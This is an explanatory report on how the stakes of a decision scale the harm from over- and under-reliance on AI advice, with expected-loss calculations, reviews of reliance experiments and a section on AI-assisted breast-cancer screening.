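# How the Stakes of a Decision Scale the Harm from Misplaced Trust in AI Advice

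## What over-reliance and under-reliance cost, and how the stakes enter the sum

People in many lines of work now take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems and then decide whether to act on it. The advice may be a reading of a medical scan, a price estimate, a list of court precedents or the answer to a shopper's question. Some of it is wrong, and wrong advice often looks just like right advice, so people can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring right advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors in each case.

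A shopper over-relies on an AI assistant when it wrongly tells her that a $40 water filter fits her refrigerator and she buys it. A driver under-relies on his navigation app when it correctly reports a closed road but he keeps to his usual route, thinking he knows better, and misses his train. Misplaced trust is trust that is too high or too low for how reliable the advice is, so it covers both cases. Trust also differs from reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record. Someone may distrust a system and follow it anyway because no other help is available.

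Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement, leads to over-reliance. Algorithm aversion, which is choosing a human over an algorithm known to perform better, leads to under-reliance. People can make both mistakes without these tendencies. For example, a careful, unbiased person will sometimes accept a wrong answer that gives no sign of being wrong.

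The stakes of a decision are how much is lost if it goes wrong, who bears the loss and whether anyone can undo it. The loss can be of one or more of five kinds: human, financial, reputational, operational and legal. According to OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, guidance from a software-security foundation, false output from language models can lead to security breaches, reputational damage and legal liability, and over-reliance makes these worse. An estimate of the total loss has to add up the different kinds without counting the same money twice, since a court settlement, for example, is both a legal and a financial loss. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a paper from the intergovernmental economic organisation on defining AI incidents, notes that financial loss is easier to quantify than reputational harm.

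### The expected loss

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Applied to AI advice, that definition needs five quantities. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, a the chance that the person accepts wrong advice, and r the chance that the person rejects right advice. Let Lo be the loss from one act of over-reliance and Lu the loss from one act of under-reliance. Then:

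expected loss per decision = p·a·Lo + (1 − p)·r·Lu

The expected harm from over-reliance is p·a·Lo, because the advice must be wrong and the person must accept it. Under-reliance does harm when the person rejects correct advice, so its expected harm is (1 − p)·r·Lu.

Suppose a system gives wrong advice 5% of the time, and its user accepts 60% of the wrong advice and rejects 10% of the right advice. Over 1,000 decisions, the user accepts 30 of the 50 pieces of wrong advice and rejects 95 of the 950 pieces of right advice. The other 875 decisions go well. With $40 at stake, as with the water filter, over-reliance costs 3% of $40, or $1.20 per decision. With $200,000 at stake, say on a piece of factory equipment, it costs $6,000 per decision, even though the system and the user make errors at the same rates as before.

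| Loss if the decision goes wrong | Over-reliance, cost per decision | Under-reliance, cost per decision (if Lu equals Lo) |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $1.20 | $3.80 |
| $2,000 | $60 | $190 |
| $20,000 | $600 | $1,900 |
| $200,000 | $6,000 | $19,000 |

Under-reliance is the more frequent mistake here, at 9.5% of decisions against 3% for over-reliance. A fairly reliable system gives much more right advice than wrong, so rejecting even a modest share of the right advice adds up to many mistakes. If the two losses are equal, under-reliance causes more than three times as much total loss as over-reliance, and it causes more until Lu drops below about 32% of Lo. Measured behaviour can follow a similar pattern. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from it, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right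 at first. Those percentages have different bases from r and a, so they cannot go straight into the formula, but they show that under-reliance occurs in practice.

How Lu compares with Lo depends on what the person falls back on. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) deals with community health workers, known in India as ASHAs. An ASHA who rejects a correct answer returns to her training, supervisors and peers, so the chatbot at worst adds nothing. If she acts on an incorrect answer, she may give the wrong dose. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, with preventable deaths as a possible result. Rejecting correct advice does more harm in this case because the doctor falls back on a wrong diagnosis, while the ASHA has sound guidance from elsewhere. The formula therefore needs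 separate symbols for the losses from over-reliance and under-reliance.

### Which mistakes to count

A measured value of a depends on what the researchers count. Raees and Papangelis set out eight possible outcomes, according to whether the person's first answer, the AI advice and the final decision are each right or wrong. Ten of their 22 studies take what they call the traditional view, which counts a wrong final decision after wrong advice as over-reliance even if the person's first answer was also wrong. Another ten follow a method that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which counts only people who started with the right answer and switched to follow wrong advice. The second count comes closer to the cost that the advice adds. If one in three accepted errors confirmed a mistake the person would have made anyway, the added cost at $200,000 is $4,000 per decision, and the traditional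 count overstates it by half.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reject the usual definition in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, arguing that it lacks statistical grounding and mixes up separate failings. A user who follows advice that is 95% likely to be right has decided sensibly, but the usual definition counts this as over-reliance the one time in 20 that the advice is wrong. For cases where the person and the AI disagree, they instead compare how often the user sides with the AI with how often a fully rational user with the same information would. They measure the shortfall as lost payoff, and separate the loss due to siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall from the loss due to siding with it on the wrong occasions.

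Measuring payoff matters most when the stakes vary. Suppose two buyers each accept 30 wrong AI recommendations, one on $40 purchases and the other on $200,000 contracts. They have the same over-reliance rate, but the first loses $1,200 and the second loses $6 million. For a mixed batch of decisions, the average loss in the formula therefore has to be the average over the decisions that go wrong.

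### When a check pays for itself

Verification means checking AI advice against independent evidence before acting on it. Suppose a check costs $50 and catches 80% of the errors that the user would otherwise accept. In the worked example, the user accepts an error in 3% of decisions, so the check prevents an average loss of 2.4% of Lo per decision. It is worth making when Lo is above about $2,083 ($50 / 0.024). Before subtracting its cost, the check would save an average of 96 cents on the $40 filter and $4,800 on the $200,000 machine.

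*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) gives a general form of this rule in a model of readers who must ignore, trust or verify research papers. A reader should verify rather than trust when the chance of an error multiplied by the damage is at least the cost of checking. If the check catches only some errors, the expected damage is first multiplied by the share it catches. Kuhle's reader believes everything that goes unchecked, so a is 100%, and the $50 check would be worth its cost once the damage reached $1,250. The threshold in the worked example is higher because the user already rejects 40% of the wrong advice unaided, which leaves fewer errors for the check to catch.

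The figure of $2,083 also moves with the design of the check:

- If the user checks only the advice that he means to accept, the threshold falls to about $1,844.
- If the check also rescues 80% of the right advice that he would have rejected, and the two losses are equal, it falls to $500.
- If the check wrongly condemns 2% of the right advice that he would have accepted, again with equal losses, it rises to about $7,250.

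False alarms matter a good deal because correct advice is common. If a check leads people to reject even a small share of that advice, the harm can offset most of the benefit of catching wrong advice.

Sometimes the only real way to check AI advice is to do the task oneself. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, work out when that is worthwhile. A right decision earns one unit, a wrong one brings a penalty, and effort is subtracted when the user does the task. The user should accept the advice if the AI's confidence is at least the user's own accuracy minus effort/(1 + penalty), assuming the stated confidence is accurate. For a person who never errs and whose effort counts as half a unit, the threshold is 75% when the penalty is 1, 95% when it is 9, and 99.5% when it is 99. Higher stakes raise the threshold and so justify more effort, but the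 threshold never exceeds the person's own accuracy. Someone who gets such decisions right 80% of the time should accept advice that is 85% likely to be right, whatever the stakes.

All of this assumes that whoever decides whether to check also bears the loss. An employee who bears only a tenth of it has reason to make the $50 check only above $20,833, so every decision between $2,083 and that figure goes unchecked, against the employer's interest. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) provides a full model of this conflict. In its illustrative example, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. A slow worker who is poor at spotting errors still gains by handing the task to the AI unchecked, because the saved effort outweighs the extra failures. The institution loses more from each failure and gains less from the saved effort, so it is worse off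 even though the worker has no bias. In the model, a small change in a worker's ability to check can also move that worker abruptly from doing the task by hand to handing it over entirely.

### Why harm may outrun the stakes, or lag behind them

With p, a and r fixed, the expected loss grows in proportion to the stakes. In practice a and r may change too, since people may examine advice harder when more depends on it (Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that they do when a right answer is worth much more to them). Extra care slows the growth of harm but can hardly stop it. If the stakes rise 5,000-fold, from $40 to $200,000, the user would have to cut acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 0.012% to hold the over-reliance loss at $1.20 per decision. Halving acceptance to 30% still leaves a loss of $3,000. And if the same wariness doubles the rejection of right advice to 20%, the under-reliance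 loss rises by $19,000 to $38,000 when both kinds of error lose the same amount, far more than the $3,000 saved.

When a user relies on AI advice repeatedly, a large loss is more likely if the errors are shared than if they are independent. Suppose a user makes 1,000 decisions and loses $2,000 each time they accept wrong advice. If the errors are independent, the user accepts about 30 of them and loses about $60,000, and the total is usually close to that. If all the advice comes from one model with a flaw that creates a 5% chance that every piece is wrong, the average loss is still $60,000. But there is a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of accepting 600 errors and losing $1.2 million. A firm that can absorb a $60,000 loss may not survive a $1.2 million one. This danger arises when one pricing error affects many purchases, as it did at the property company Zillow.

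Shared errors weaken checks too. Kuhle cites a comparison of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. A second AI system therefore catches fewer of the first one's errors than its own accuracy would suggest. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams' over-reliance rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on an incorrect answer. Checking published sources offers only partial protection. In Kuhle's model, if independent papers are right 80% of the time, a summary of the majority view starts to repeat the AI's mistakes once more than 37.5% of the papers have copied their answer from the same AI.

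Harm also depends on whether the loss can be undone. The shopper can return the filter and lose only the postage, so her true loss is well under $40, but a patient cannot return a wrong dose. Someone who notices a reversible mistake late can still recover part of the loss, while only a check before the decision helps with an irreversible one. Refunds, insurance and a second signature on large contracts make harm rise more slowly than the stakes, because they keep the final loss below the sum at risk or make the error less likely to get through.

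### Rare mistakes and better systems

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* turns much of this into a procedure for people who build AI products, particularly products whose output draws on a reliable source such as a specialist database. The builders first assess three risk factors: the mistakes the system makes, the impact of accepting them, and the characteristics of the users. The risk is higher when users are new to the task, know little about AI or have high overall trust in it. Microsoft suggests imagining the resulting news headline, such as "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data." It states that the negative impact is higher for high-stakes tasks, and warns that rare mistakes "might be harder to detect" and may still have a high impact.

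The builders then try to give users a realistic picture of the system, signal when to verify its answers, and make verification easier. Easier verification directly lowers the stakes at which checking is worthwhile. If a better display of sources cuts the cost of a check from $50 to $10, that threshold falls from $2,083 to about $417. Microsoft cautions that such remedies can backfire, since explanations can raise trust even when they are incorrect, and simply showing sources can make people trust an answer more.

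The framework addresses over-reliance but has no matching procedure for under-reliance. Suppose that 5% of the advice is wrong, and that warnings and confirmation screens cut the acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40% but raise the rejection of right advice from 10% to 15%. Over-reliance then falls by 1 percentage point of all decisions, and under-reliance rises by 4.75 points. The change reduces total harm only where accepting wrong advice does more than 4.75 times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

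*Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), an earlier review of about 60 papers by two of the Microsoft framework's lead contributors, describes users as the last line of defence against AI failures where policymakers call for human oversight. As AI systems improve and mistakes become rarer, users have less reason to check. If the error rate in the worked example falls from 5% to 1%, the $50 check is worth making only if the potential loss is at least about $10,417. In Huang and colleagues' model, higher AI quality can likewise lead some workers to delegate too much to the AI and leave the institution worse off.

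Total harm can then rise while the error rate falls. If the error rate is 5% and users accept 60% of the errors, over-reliance costs $60,000 across 1,000 decisions worth $2,000 each. Suppose the error rate falls to 1% and the organisation responds by handing over decisions worth $20,000 each. Over-reliance now costs $120,000 per 1,000 decisions. If the rarer errors are also harder to spot, and users accept 90% of them, the loss is $180,000. With acceptance unchanged, a fivefold cut in the error rate lowers this harm only if the average loss per error grows less than fivefold.

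Using AI advice can still be the right choice when it leads to larger losses, because people working alone also make mistakes. If they got 2% of the same 1,000 decisions wrong, at $20,000 each, they would lose $400,000. With the advice, at 60% acceptance, they lose the $120,000 plus about $40,000 from rejecting correct advice and then making their own errors. NIST lists this human baseline among the difficulties of measuring AI risk, because AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently.

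## Experiments that raised the stakes and measured how people used AI advice

The expected loss from AI advice grows in proportion to the stakes only if the stakes don't change how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Researchers have begun to test whether that holds. People with more to lose might examine each piece of advice more closely and make both mistakes less often. They might also become warier of all the AI's advice, which would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Or they might feel less able to decide on their own and rely on the AI more.

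Experimenters cannot put a patient's life or a company's survival at risk, so they raise the stakes by paying for right answers, sometimes also taking money away for wrong ones, or by telling participants a story in which a mistake would do serious harm. Payment has made people somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still followed it more than half the time. Reliance was worse in both experiments that used such a story, though one of them also changed the payment.

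### Refusing an algorithm that works better

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business that provided one service, and to choose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry it out. For some students, the service was driving, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal case files. For the others, it was matching people on a dating site, providing recipes for a cooking box or forecasting the weather.

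In all six cases, the students knew that the algorithm had a 70% chance of success and the experts had 60%. They received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service they chose succeeded, which was decided by a card draw with those odds. Choosing the experts therefore reduced the chance of success by 10 percentage points and lowered their average payment by 40 cents. Filiz and colleagues count every such choice as algorithm aversion.

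Before choosing, the students rated how serious the situation was on a scale from 0 to 10. Driving, scans and case files averaged 9.0, and the other three services averaged 6.5. In the group with the more serious scenarios, 35 of 71 students (49.3%) refused the algorithm, compared with 21 of 72 (29.2%) in the group with the less serious ones. Each refusal lowered the chance of success by 10 percentage points, so the average chance fell by about 4.9 percentage points in the more serious scenarios and 2.9 in the less serious ones.

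That amounts to about 49 avoidable failures per 1,000 customers in the grave services and 29 in the trivial ones. Each failure in a grave service also does more damage. If it did 100 times as much, the refusals would do about 169 times as much harm in total, so the harm from under-reliance would grow faster than the stakes. Filiz and colleagues had predicted fewer refusals in the grave services, because people try harder when a decision is important. They call their result the tragedy of algorithm aversion.

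The payment was the same in every scenario, so the stakes differed only in the imagined harm to other people. The services also differ in ways that have little to do with gravity. Students may not have believed that a driverless car is more reliable than a driver, despite the instructions, while computer-made weather forecasts are familiar. When Filiz and colleagues regrouped the six services by how common automation already is, 52.9% of students chose the algorithm for the less automated services and 68.5% for the more automated ones. That gap is smaller than the one for gravity and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), but familiarity with automation remains a possible explanation for the students' choices.

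The size of the effect is also uncertain. Across all the students, each extra point of perceived gravity was associated with a 3.9 percentage point lower chance of choosing the algorithm (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3). The students considered even the "trivial" services fairly serious, giving the recipes an average gravity rating of 7.9. Asking them to rate gravity before choosing may also have drawn their attention to what could go wrong.

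Earlier studies conflict, as Filiz and colleagues acknowledge. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people's distrust of algorithms varied with the task. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova varied how badly an algorithm's error hurt someone, such as by wrongly denying them a job or a loan, and found that the severity did not affect people's aversion to the algorithm. Neither team paid participants for success or made the algorithm clearly the better option, so participants lost nothing by disliking it. The evidence that people reject a clearly better algorithm more often when the stakes are higher therefore comes largely from one small experiment.

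### Why payment should help

A simple economic argument predicts that higher stakes will reduce over-reliance on AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) starts from Bansal and colleagues' rule that a rational person accepts advice somewhat less reliable than her own judgement because it saves effort. As the reward and penalty grow, saving effort justifies a smaller loss of reliability. On this view, people over-rely on AI in low-stakes tasks because thinking is not worth the effort, and they should stop as the stakes rise.

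The argument assumes that people know how reliable they and the AI are, and that effort improves their answers. Both assumptions hold fairly well for a sum that anyone can work out with a little patience, but poorly for a question whose answer the person has no way to find.

### Payment and feedback on reasoning problems

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems of the first sort, taken from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each has a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first of three experiments, people who consulted it followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time.

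The third experiment tested whether participants could do better when given bonuses and feedback. Each of the 450 online participants answered seven problems, one of them without the chatbot. A group of 238 earned $0.20 for each right answer, along with an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback.

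| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice after consulting the chatbot | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Rejected right advice after consulting the chatbot | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Solved the problem when the chatbot's answer was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the problem when the chatbot's answer was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the problem with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

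Both over-reliance and under-reliance fell, so these people became more suspicious of the chatbot and also better at telling right advice from wrong. This is the most encouraging result in this literature, but the effect is small compared with the range of stakes in real life. The drop in acceptance of wrong advice from 80% to 57.7% would offset about a 39% rise in the stakes. If the sum at risk doubles, the expected loss from over-reliance still rises.

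Nave says in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". Without bonuses, participants did 11.7 points worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. With bonuses and feedback, they did 18.7 points worse, because their scores improved more without the chatbot than with its wrong advice. The size of the gap is uncertain because each person answered only one problem without the chatbot, but there is no sign that payment and feedback removed the harm.

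These averages include people who rarely or never consulted the chatbot. Among those who consulted it at least twice, bonuses and feedback raised accuracy on problems with wrong advice from 26.8% to 40.6%. People who consulted it at most once got 59.9% of those problems right with bonuses and feedback. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the difference between the two groups partly reflects the kind of people in each. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with greater trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and followed its wrong advice more often.

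The design cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. A person who has just learned that the chatbot gave her a wrong answer has a reason to distrust it that is unrelated to the stakes. Doctors, lawyers and investors seldom find out within seconds whether they were right. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, so the feedback quickly exposed its errors. Feedback on a tool that errs once in 100 answers would mostly confirm that the tool can be trusted.

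### Wrong answers where "I don't know" would have paid

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) varied only the money. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Little online text describes such details, so a language model is likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

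When nothing was at stake, people with access to the AI rarely declined to answer. In the first two experiments, they declined 6% and 3% of the questions, compared with 36% and 44% for people without AI. In the other three experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined. The following results come from the experiment in which every question came with a reminder of these terms. The share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting the shares of right answers and declined questions.

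| Group | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| With AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |
| Without AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Without AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |

When money was at stake, the share of wrong answers from people with AI fell by 11 percentage points. Roughly half of these became right answers and half became "I don't know". People also asked for advice less often, on 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27. But even with money at stake, people with AI declined to answer only a fifth as often as people without AI, and gave wrong answers more than twice as often.

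Under the payment terms, those percentages mean that people with AI lost an average of 6 cents per question, or 36 cents over all six. People without AI lost about half a cent per question. Anyone who answered "I don't know" to every question would have lost nothing.

The results held in Marcoccia and colleagues' last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results. Among people shown the advice, putting money at stake doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14% and raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 1% to 7%. With money at stake but no AI, 39% of answers were "I don't know". The researchers had predicted that money would do less to encourage "I don't know" when AI was available, but none of the three experiments showed this. Where money had an effect, it added a similar number of percentage points with or without AI, but people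 with AI started from almost zero.

Participants' confidence ratings suggest why the penalty had so little effect. With equal gains and losses, answering makes money on average whenever a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI and money at stake rated theirs at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for people without AI. By their own estimate, most of those with AI had good reason to answer. They greatly overestimated their chances, and a penalty for wrong answers does little to deter people who think they are probably right.

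Raising both payments to $1,000 would not change that 50% threshold, although it would give people a stronger reason to look for the right answer elsewhere. The threshold would rise if the penalty for a wrong answer were larger than the reward for a right one. With a penalty nine times the reward, answering would be worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Many serious decisions are similarly unbalanced, since a missed diagnosis can do far more harm than a correct one does good, but none of these experiments set the penalty higher than the reward.

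Nearly all the advice was deliberately wrong, so the experiments can measure over-reliance but not under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. The error rates also do not predict what would happen with other systems. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the rest. The researchers also did not record whether people who overruled the AI had looked up the answer.

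### More time spent, and more wrong advice accepted

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) used a task closer to medicine and set the stakes with both a story and money. Participants looked at made-up X-rays of creatures built from blocks and decided whether each creature had an invented bone disease. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two symptoms from a list. Participants diagnosed 40 X-rays without help, then the same 40 in a different order with suggestions from an AI. The suggestions were right for 28 X-rays and wrong for 12.

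For 24 participants, the disease was mild and easily treated, and they could earn a £1.50 bonus. For the other 28, the disease was life-threatening, the treatment was invasive, a warning appeared on the screen, and the bonus was £4.50. Johnson expected the higher stakes to make people slower, more accurate and less likely to accept wrong advice.

They were slower and no more accurate, and they accepted wrong advice more often. Johnson measures over-reliance as the share of cases the AI misdiagnosed in which the participant's final diagnosis was also wrong, and under-reliance as the share of cases the AI diagnosed correctly in which the participant's final diagnosis was wrong. Only over-reliance differed significantly between the groups, with a small to medium effect.

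That measure also counts people who had made the same mistake before they saw the advice. Johnson therefore looked separately at cases where a participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. The median participant kept the right answer in 42% of these cases in the low-stakes group and 33% in the raised-stakes group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The groups did not differ significantly in how often people switched to right advice after a wrong first answer, with medians of 61% and 67%.

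With 52 participants and only 12 wrong suggestions each, a few unusual people could account for much of this. The accuracy targets also differed: the low-stakes bonus began to shrink below 75% and reached zero at 60%, while the raised-stakes bonus began to shrink below 90% and reached zero at 75%. Someone who copied every AI diagnosis would score 70%, earning part of the smaller bonus and none of the larger one. People under raised stakes thus had a strong financial reason not to copy the AI, and they had seen it make mistakes during practice, which makes their greater over-reliance more striking. But because the experiment varied the difficulty of the target along with the stakes, pressure from a target that seemed out of reach could have produced the same behaviour.

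It is not even certain that the groups felt different stakes. Asked how important the diagnoses were, the median participant in each group gave the top score of 5, and the two groups reported similar trust in the AI. (Everyone received the full £4.50 in the end, but they learned this only afterwards.)

In Johnson's low-stakes group, the odds of sticking with a right answer against wrong advice roughly tripled with each additional standard deviation of time people took. Under raised stakes, taking longer made almost no difference, since the odds ratio for time (3.09) multiplied by the adjustment for raised stakes (0.32) is about 1. These estimates don't support Johnson's description of people under raised stakes as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took. The time people took is also weak evidence of cause, because they take longer over X-rays they find hard.

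### Why the results differ

The students who refused the algorithm were deciding who should do a job, with no answer of their own and no output to inspect. Participants in the other experiments saw a specific answer and could compare it with their own thinking. A person can object to a machine assessing criminal cases and still defer to a machine's fluent answer when she has a question to resolve. High stakes could therefore make people slower to adopt a good system without making them better at catching its errors once they use it.

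Whether caution appears to help also depends on the quality of the advice. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, almost all of the advice was wrong, so anything that made people consult the AI less was likely to improve their answers. In Filiz and colleagues' experiment, the algorithm was the better choice every time, so the same caution could only do harm. An experiment needs a mixture of right and wrong advice to test whether people are better at telling the two apart when the stakes are higher. Shaw and Nave's participants were better at this under higher stakes, but Johnson's were not.

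A change in what people are paid for can reduce reliance on good and bad advice alike, even when the stakes stay the same. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs, with an AI's suggestion and its confidence shown beside each one. The most that anyone could earn was £1.80 in all three groups:

- The first group earned 6 pence for every right answer, however they reached it.
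- A second group earned 3 pence for a right answer and another 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves.
- For the third group the extra payment was 6 pence, but it was available only when the AI's confidence was low.

The bonus is meant to cancel the discount for effort. In their model, it does so exactly when it equals the cost of effort divided by the person's accuracy, so someone who is right 80% of the time and values her effort at 2 pence needs a bonus of 2.5 pence. Participants accepted the AI's suggestion on 50.5% of photographs without a bonus, 13.0% with the bonus on every photograph and 19.9% with the targeted bonus. Where the AI was better than people, acceptance fell from 73.4% without a bonus to 29.7% with the bonus on every photograph and 52.3% with the targeted one, which Holstein and colleagues describe as under-reliance.

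It is doubtful how much of that was real. On those photographs, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 84.1% and 87.1%, probably because many people clicked "solve" and then submitted the answer the AI showed them. Some admitted doing this to collect the bonus. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 64.3% without a bonus to 63.2% and 65.3% with one. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as highly significant after weighting their data, but with 60 people in each group, differences of about a tenth of a standard deviation would ordinarily be too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment mainly shows that people respond to whatever earns them money, and that a record of who accepted the advice can be misleading.

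Money and a grave story also appeal to different motives. Payment makes a right answer worth more to the person giving it. A story about a dying patient or a prison sentence makes people feel responsible for others, and some may feel that a human ought to make such decisions even if more of them go wrong. In Filiz and colleagues' experiment, acting on that belief cost a student 40 cents on average. Filiz and colleagues suspect that doubling the payment would change little, but they did not test this. Johnson changed the story, the bonus and the target together, so the results don't show which of them mattered.

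The most useful explanation is probably whether people could check the answer. A participant who doubts the chatbot's solution to a reasoning problem can work through it again and see the mistake, but she cannot work out the colour of a turtle in a film she has not seen. Johnson's X-rays fall in between because the symptoms are visible but hard to judge, and Johnson suggests that people who could not confirm their own diagnosis deferred to the AI under pressure. In one experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the explanation that made the AI's errors most obvious reduced average over-reliance to 0%. The paper treats that figure as preliminary and calls for more participants, but it fits the idea that people rely less on wrong advice when they can check it.

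The economic rule leads to the same conclusion. Higher stakes shrink the discount for effort, which removes over-reliance that comes from saving effort. They don't improve a person's own chance of being right or correct her mistaken belief that the AI is reliable. They also don't help her spot an error that she couldn't have found with any amount of effort.

### What nobody has tested

All of these experiments used students, online workers or volunteers at a university laboratory, and the largest bonus for the whole task was £4.50. No participant could lose a job, a professional licence or a reputation, and no real patient or client would suffer from a mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2000 in which holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced over-reliance on automated aids, which suggests that professional consequences could reduce it more than a bonus of a few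 cents. Those consequences could also make professionals more willing to follow the machine, if doing so seems easier to defend afterwards. Experiments on radiologists come closer to real work because their participants are trained for the task.

None of the experiments gave people the same task at several levels of stakes, such as $1, $100 and $10,000. Most compare only two conditions, so they can show whether reliance changed between them, but not how fast it changes as the stakes rise or whether the improvement from payment levels off. Filiz and colleagues relate choices to a scale of perceived gravity, but across six different services. They call for studies that vary the gravity within a single service, such as scans for a life-threatening illness and scans for a minor one.

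The AI also made far more mistakes than most organisations would tolerate. It was wrong on 30% of Johnson's X-rays, about half of Shaw and Nave's problems and nearly all of the film questions. People who see an error every few minutes have a chance to become suspicious. It remains unknown how someone would treat a high-stakes answer from a tool that had been right 200 times in a row.

Serious decisions often come with a deadline, but Shaw and Nave tested time limits and payment in separate experiments. A 30-second limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice once they had consulted the chatbot (74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it), but it lowered accuracy when people worked without a chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. Nobody has combined a short deadline with a large reward, so it is unclear whether paying people would still make them more careful when they have little time.

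The largest omission from these experiments may be the chance to verify the AI's advice. When a decision matters, people outside a laboratory can ask a colleague, order another test, call the supplier or postpone the choice. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Johnson's participants had only a tutorial to consult. The experiments therefore show how well people weigh AI advice when they have little besides their own judgement to compare it with, but not how often people with more at stake would seek independent evidence.

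## Breast-cancer screening: when radiologists follow or overrule AI

Unlike the participants in those experiments, radiologists who read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) can injure a patient by trusting a wrong answer. A screening programme invites women without symptoms, and its radiologists decide whether to recall each woman for more tests. If they miss a cancer, doctors may treat it later and less successfully, and a healthy woman who is recalled goes through needless anxiety and tests. AI software now gives advice on this decision, and radiologists can make either mistake by following or overruling that advice.

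### How AI enters the reading

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists independently read four images of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, they recall the woman for further tests, which may include an ultrasound, an MRI scan or a biopsy. Of every 1,000 women in the study, the programme recalled about 42, took biopsies from 10 and found cancer in 6.

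Software from the German company Vara added several steps:

1. Before a radiologist reads the images, the software scores how suspicious they look.
2. It tags the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as "normal". The tag is visible in the radiologist's worklist before she opens the images.
3. The most suspicious 1.5% trigger a "safety net". The radiologist first reads the images without help. If she judges them normal, an alert marks the suspicious area, and she must accept or reject the prompt.
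4. The remaining examinations, about 42%, come with no advice.

If she accepts the prompt, the case goes to the consensus conference, so her colleagues still check it before anyone recalls the woman.

In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each examination. One radiologist read examinations with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also highlighted suspicious findings.

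A low score in this system therefore removes a human check. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, tested the version of the software that MASAI used. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so about one in eight would have gone to a single reader.

### What each mistake costs

In screening, either mistake can cause the larger loss, depending on what the AI advised.

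| AI advice | Over-reliance (accepting it when wrong) | Under-reliance (rejecting it when right) |
|---|---|---|
| The images look suspicious | Needless recall | Missed cancer |
| The images look normal | Missed cancer | Needless recall |

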